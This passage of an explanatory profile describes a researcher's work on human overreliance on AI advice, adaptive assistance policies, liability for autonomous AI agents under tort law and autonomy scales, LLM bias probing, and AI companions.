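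The policy for accuracy mostly showed recommendations when the AI system was right and withheld them when it was wrong. For people low in need for cognition, it also offered the on-demand button when the AI system was wrong. This may have worked because these people clicked the button only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, so the button was almost the same as no help. The policy for learning gave them explanations alone more often, so they had to reach their own conclusions.

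Two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, tested the policies. In both, people made more accurate decisions under the accuracy policy than when they were shown a recommendation and explanation on every question. Some groups achieved complementarity, meaning that they did better with AI help than either people or the AI system did alone. In the first experiment, people high in need for cognition reached 75% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the AI system and 59% for people alone.

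Learning was much harder to improve. The learning policy beat the accuracy policy on the final test only in the first experiment, and only for people low in need for cognition. One reason may be a lack of data, since the 142 people made about 3,400 assisted decisions, or only about 13 for each of the 256 state-action pairs. Buçinca and colleagues also suspect that the second experiment gave people too few questions to learn from.

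The second experiment complicated the common theory that people overrely on AI because they don't think about its advice. Participants low in need for cognition learned more when they saw explanations alone than when they saw explanations with recommendations, but they also overrelied more. Someone can think carefully about a misleading explanation and still be persuaded by it.

As in the personalisation study, the policy was given information about whether the AI system was right, which the researchers acknowledge is unrealistic. The results are still relevant to regulation. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, notes that the EU AI Act and other frameworks call for human oversight on the assumption that a person will catch an algorithm's errors, and that a poorly designed interaction could undermine that assumption.

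People sometimes fail to reach a goal because they don't persist, even when they know what to do. Someone with a knee injury may skip the daily exercises because each session is tedious and the benefit is months away. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and three co-authors, 2024) models such a person as a boundedly rational agent, one who plans towards a goal but with flawed settings. One setting is the discount factor, which determines how much value a reward loses with each day of waiting. At 0.99 per day, a reward 30 days away keeps about 74% of its value, but at 0.9 it keeps only 4%, so skipping today's exercises looks sensible. The AI agent chooses interventions that change these settings. Using a simple model of the person helps the AI personalise its interventions before the person gives up, and lets researchers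 see why it intervened. The team showed with proofs and experiments that this approach can produce helpful interventions even for people who are more complex than the model.

### Overreliance on language models

In September 2025, Swaroop and his co-authors argued in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) that measuring and reducing overreliance on large language models must become central to how researchers study these models and how companies deploy them. The current version has 17 authors, including two from the UK AI Security Institute.

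They name risks to individuals and to society, including errors in high-stakes decisions, problems for governance and the loss of people's own skills. Some evidence of skill loss comes from real workplaces. Buçinca and colleagues cite accountants who had used a system to manage fixed assets for years, and whose decline in skill became apparent only when the system was discontinued.

Ibrahim and colleagues trace overreliance to the models, the design of the products around them and the biases of their users. For example, a chatbot can write just as fluently when it is wrong, so readers can learn little about the quality of an answer from its prose. The paper identifies three gaps in how researchers have measured overreliance, proposes three directions for better measurement, and suggests ways to ensure that the models add to human abilities rather than undermine them.

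The alien task shows why researchers need better measurements. The task works because every puzzle has a known best answer and participants either copy the recommendation or don't. But someone who asks a chatbot to draft a report may keep half of it, rewrite the rest and never find out which parts were wrong. Counting copied answers also misses slower harms such as lost skill, which researchers can detect only by testing people without the AI system, ideally months later.

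### Do the results apply to experts and chatbots?

Another team also found that adaptive help can reduce overreliance. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) adapted an AI assistant's behaviour to the user's current trust in it, which improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. They also reduced overreliance by forcing pauses at chosen moments. Similarly, in the alien study, slowing overreliers down seemed to help them on hard puzzles.

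Evidence on experts is more mixed. Buçinca and colleagues note that experts often rely on AI much as other people do, but don't know whether experts would learn from it in the same way. In medical research that Swaroop and colleagues discuss, less experienced experts trusted AI more than experienced ones did. This difference can't be seen in a group of online participants who are all new to the task. Other research that Swaroop and colleagues cite found that AI-before and AI-after took equally long, so the time saved in the alien task may not occur elsewhere.

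The effect of time pressure may depend on when it applies. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and others, who used only AI-after and found that giving people less time to reconsider their first answer usually made them rely on the advice less. A rushed person may accept the AI's advice, but may also keep an answer they have already given.

Overreliance also differs from poor decision-making, as Schoeffer (2025) and co-authors emphasise. In the alien study, time pressure raised overreliance on AI-before by 18 percentage points but lowered the score by only three, so reporting just one of these numbers would give a misleading picture of the other.

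The sizes of these effects are a poor guide to how large they would be with current chatbots. The simulated AI systems gave bad advice on more than a quarter of questions, so attentive participants had many chances to notice. People may check a chatbot less if it is wrong much less often, just as trained airport screeners miss items that rarely appear. The alien task's explanations were also easy to verify, whereas users may not know enough to check a chatbot's legal or medical answers. These differences suggest that overreliance could be worse with a good chatbot than in the experiments, at least when the chatbot is wrong. But its users may still make better decisions overall, because it is wrong less often.

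## What has he contributed to AI governance, and what views has he signed?

Swaroop's main contribution to AI governance is a group of 2024 workshop papers on who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. He and his co-authors propose assigning liability according to control, so developers would bear more of it as agents act with less supervision. In 2025 he also co-wrote position papers on testing language models for bias and on the risks of AI companions, and helped organise a workshop on technical AI governance. These papers mostly draw on existing research for their arguments. He doesn't seem to have published a statement of his own views on AI risk.

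### Which harms should a developer foresee?

An AI agent is a system that can plan and carry out a series of actions for someone without constant supervision. If one causes harm, the victim may be able to claim compensation under tort law, which applies even between people who have no contract with each other. Many claims would rest on *negligence*, so the victim would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused foreseeable harm. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) gives the example of a café owner who leaves a cellar hatch open and should expect that a customer might fall in. *Strict liability* doesn't depend on care, so a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even after taking every reasonable precaution.

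A policy brief from the European think tank Interface develops one of the 2024 workshop papers. Swaroop is not a listed author, but he is thanked in the acknowledgements, along with Weiwei Pan of Harvard and Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University, for "guiding the paper's direction and offering critical input".

Interface gives several reasons why negligence is hard to prove when an agent causes harm. The victim may not know that an agent was involved. One company may have trained the model, another written the software that connects it to the web, and a third designed the interface, so it is unclear whose mistake caused the harm. Nobody programs the exact steps an agent takes toward its goal, which makes it easier for a developer to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

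All this is harder to analyse because there is no accepted definition of an agent. Dunlop, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: AI Agents & Liability* that we can look at a system's properties instead. In another version of the paper, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues name three: autonomy, complexity and adaptability. Roughly, these are how much the system does without a person, how wide a range of actions it can take, and how far it changes its behaviour as circumstances change.

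The next step is to look up what researchers already know about systems with those properties. If studies have documented a type of harm, a developer should have foreseen it. The same studies often show how to reduce the harm, which helps a court decide what a reasonable developer would have done and who was best able to prevent the harm.

Suppose an agent drafts prescriptions and a doctor approves each one. User studies have found that people in a hurry accept more bad advice, so a company that sells this agent to busy hospitals could hardly claim that it couldn't have foreseen a careless approval. A court might expect the company to have tested the approval screen on rushed doctors.

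This approach fits existing negligence law, because courts consider academic research and industry standards when deciding what counts as reasonable care. It should work best for harms that someone has studied. A new kind of failure might still count as unforeseeable, and a small developer may not know about a result from a recent workshop.

### A scale borrowed from self-driving cars

The same five authors (Connor Dunlop, Pan, Julia Smakman, Lisa Soder and Swaroop) proposed an autonomy scale for AI agents in *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, the workshop paper behind Interface's brief. Kolt joined them on another version, *Levels of Autonomy* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2024). They modelled the scale on the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

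Under that Act, someone can sit in the driver's seat as the "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself. If the car runs a red light, the company behind the self-driving system is responsible for the offence. The person keeps other duties, such as making sure passengers wear seatbelts. If the car has no user-in-charge, the company is responsible for all driving offences. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, the insurer compensates the injured person promptly, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

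Interface sorts agents into five levels based on how broad their tasks are, whether the user or the agent decides when and how to act, and which outside tools and websites the agent can reach. The table combines the brief's descriptions of each level.

| Level | Typical agent | Who is mainly liable | Strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Does a few narrow tasks under close supervision | User | Unlikely |
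| 3 | Makes more decisions, but may need approval for payments | User, with some shift towards developers | Unlikely |
| 4 | Pursues broad goals, perhaps with limits on websites or spending | Increasingly developers | Depends on the built-in checks |
| 5 | Pursues open-ended goals with minimal human input | Mainly developers | Possibly |

The boundary is unclear at level 3. In the brief's summary, responsibility starts to move at levels 3 and 4, but in the main text users are still "in charge" at level 3. "Developers" here means everyone who builds the model or the software around it. Interface would often hold them jointly responsible, so that the victim doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake.

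Suppose a café owner uses an agent to buy nut-free biscuits, but the agent orders biscuits that contain almonds, and a customer has a severe allergic reaction. Interface doesn't discuss a case like this, but its principles suggest different answers at different levels.

At level 2, the agent might only reorder products from a list the owner wrote. If the almond biscuits were on the list, the owner would have made the mistake and would be liable.

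At level 4, the agent might search several shops and ask the owner to approve an order. If the approval page listed the ingredients, the owner should have read them. More of the liability should fall on the developer if the page showed only a price and a photograph, because the owner then had little chance to catch the error.

At level 5, the agent might choose the shop, pay and restock the café without asking anyone. The developer would then bear most of the liability if the agent didn't check ingredients. The owner could still be at fault for letting an unsupervised agent buy food for people with allergies.

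At all of these levels, the owner could have read the packet before serving the biscuits. The agent's autonomy therefore can't settle the case alone, because people often have a chance to prevent the harm after the agent has finished. They have much less chance with a self-driving car, since the harm usually happens while the car is in control.

### Are agents enough like cars?

Driving is a fairly well-defined task, so lawmakers can compare a car with a human driver. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the UK Act requires safety principles under which authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". An equivalent standard is much harder to define for an agent that might both book a holiday and edit a company's accounts.

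The Act also requires the authorities to approve a self-driving car before it goes on the road. Interface acknowledges that general agents have no such approval system, so a user can't rely on an official judgement that the product is safe. It concludes that users must take more care in choosing an agent, and that developers must give them clear information about its abilities and safety.

The British model is a useful example of how to divide responsibility in advance, but it was largely untested when the researchers borrowed it. Interface noted in April 2025 that self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the Act gave companies the right incentives or got victims paid quickly. The Act also left much of the detail to later regulations.

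Another problem is that if operators are liable only for agents they control, they can escape liability by giving up control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes how Kolt raises this objection to the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Kolt would instead divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

Interface identifies the same danger at level 5, where users might deploy an agent carelessly because they expect the developer to pay. It proposes that users keep a duty to choose and oversee their agents with care, so that neither side is completely free of liability. This seems right, but it means that the level of autonomy is only a starting point for deciding who pays.

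The scale could also encourage approvals that are only a formality. Interface hopes that developers will add controls, such as sign-off for payments, to reduce their own liability. These controls would help users who read what they approve, but if users are rushed, as in Swaroop's experiments with timers, sign-off may protect the developer more than the customer. Interface partly addresses this by asking developers to add safeguards for cases where human oversight falls short.

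Nobody has a reliable way to measure an agent's level either. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a different five-level scale based on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability and the environment it works in. Interface includes access to the outside world in its levels. An agent that can use the whole web but asks before every purchase might therefore rank differently on the two scales.

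### Rival approaches and the law in late 2026

Other researchers would start from existing law. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) treat the user as a principal who delegates a task, much as an employer does. The café owner could then be liable for negligent selection if the agent was plainly unsuitable for buying food, or for negligent supervision if the owner never checked its orders. This approach would let courts apply established rules. However, Gabison and Xian note that an AI agent can't consent to the relationship as a human agent does, and that users may find it hard to notice defects.

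In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI has much in common with traditional products and needs only targeted changes to tort law. For example, courts could treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. They have handled uncertain causes in medical malpractice cases, where nobody can be sure better treatment would have saved the patient. If Herbosch is right, an autonomy scale could still help courts judge reasonable care, but there would be less need for new legal categories.

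A report from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, considers two alternatives to ordinary tort claims. D'Souza explains in *New Report Explores Liability for Agentic AI* that one is to give companies immunity if they adopt certain governance measures. The other is a compensation scheme that pays victims quickly without deciding who was at fault.

The EU has moved towards product liability law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), member states have until December 2026 to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive covers software and makes producers strictly liable for defects, including those that arise as a system learns after its release. If the claimant has shown damage and the company withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes a defect. The European Commission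 announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing a separate proposal for an AI Liability Directive.

In the biscuit case, an injured customer in the EU could therefore claim against the agent's producer without proving carelessness or the agent's level of autonomy. The customer would still have to show that the software was defective, and one bad order might not be enough. The scale seems more useful for a negligence claim against the café owner.

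Other parts of the law are less settled. *Law at the Speed of AI*, from November 2026, describes AI agents as economic actors without a clear legal status. A United Nations model law from 2024 covers when an automated system's actions count as those of the person using it, but this matters most for contracts. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, analyzes a hypothetical case under both negligence and strict liability.

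There has been more progress on the records that any of these approaches would need. Anita Srinivasan (2026) reports that the US standards agency NIST made agent identity a priority of an initiative it announced in February 2026. The OpenTelemetry project has published common formats for logging what agents do. In the biscuit case, a good log would show what the owner asked for, what the agent read about the ingredients and who approved the order.

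### Testing language models for bias

Regulators who want to limit bias in AI need a way to measure it. Researchers measure it with *probes*, tests that look for patterns such as linking women with nursing. In the preprint *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* (2025), Kirsten Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan point out that these probes have multiplied and can give conflicting results. A developer could therefore make a model look fair by choosing a test that gives favorable results.

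In *Position: Rethinking LLM Bias Probing*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) argue that the field lacks good criteria for choosing probes, a way to reconcile conflicting results, and a theory of when the results will apply to real users. They propose a framework, EcoLevels, that compares probes by their ecological validity (how closely the test resembles real use) and by the level of abstraction at which they measure bias.

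For example, one probe might check whether a model predicts "she" after a sentence about a nurse. Another might have it write job references for Maria and Mark, who have identical records. The results could differ without either being wrong, because the first probe tests an association between words and the second tests how the model handles a realistic request. The second is more useful to a company that wants to use the model to write references.

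Psychologists have faced similar problems with people. Morehouse and colleagues cite research in which implicit attitudes to Afrocentric hair were a stronger predictor than general anti-Black attitudes. This suggests that a measure should match the behaviour we want to predict. Their poster on the paper gives five lessons, including that researchers need to translate concepts developed for humans before applying them to models. For instance, "implicit bias" in a person has no obvious counterpart in a language model.

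Another 2025 paper, *Bias in Language Models*, supports their concern about real use. It compared standard bias metrics with tests based on children's bedtime stories, user personas and English-learning exercises, and found no significant correlation. The model that was least biased on the standard tests was also least biased on the longer outputs no more often than chance. This shows that the choice of probe matters, but not that EcoLevels picks the right ones. To find that out, researchers would have to use the framework to predict how models behave with real users, then check the predictions.

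### AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. In *AI Companions Are Not the Solution to Loneliness*, Raedler, Swaroop and Pan (2025) argue that many of the harms people have reported are foreseeable and preventable results of how companies design these products. They use research on machine learning and human-computer interaction to link specific design choices to risks, and suggest technical changes and regulation. They presented the paper at two workshops at ICLR 2025.

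The argument resembles the one about liability. If a known design choice leads to a known harm, a company can't easily blame the user or call the outcome a surprise. But Raedler and colleagues rely on earlier research and documented cases, which can show that a harm happens without showing how common it is or whether the benefits outweigh it.

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that a companion reduced loneliness over a week. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Both could be true, since a chatbot might comfort someone tonight but make them less likely to call a friend over the following months. The paper's title therefore overstates the evidence on short-term use, though it may be right about long-term use.

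*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) takes a similar approach and uses it to form hypotheses that researchers could test. One trait it covers is that relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint. Another is that the company may shut the product down, which could leave a user grieving for their companion.

### Workshops and public statements

Swaroop helped organise the Workshop on Technical AI Governance, held at ICML on 19 July 2025, with Ben Bucknall, Soder, Carlos Mougan, Fazl Barez, Anka Reuel, Michael Osborne and Robert Trager. Bucknall and Soder opened and closed the day, and the schedule lists more than 20 contributions. The conference's entry for the 2026 edition names only Soder and Kevin Wei, so Swaroop doesn't appear to have led it, although the entry may leave out people with smaller roles.

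Policy is a fairly small part of how Swaroop describes his research. His student profile at Cambridge was entirely about algorithms. In January 2026, his homepage covered his work on AI policies in only half a sentence, after mentioning his work on designing algorithms and adapting AI systems to different users.

The talks he lists are also mostly technical. In April 2024, for example, he spoke at Northeastern and Tufts universities on "Quick and accurate knowledge adaptation in machine learning". One paper from that year appeared at a workshop on AI alignment, but it was about a method for working out someone's goals from their behaviour. None of the talk titles is about AI risk, and he doesn't seem to have posted publicly about how likely a catastrophe is, when very capable AI might arrive or whether companies should slow down.
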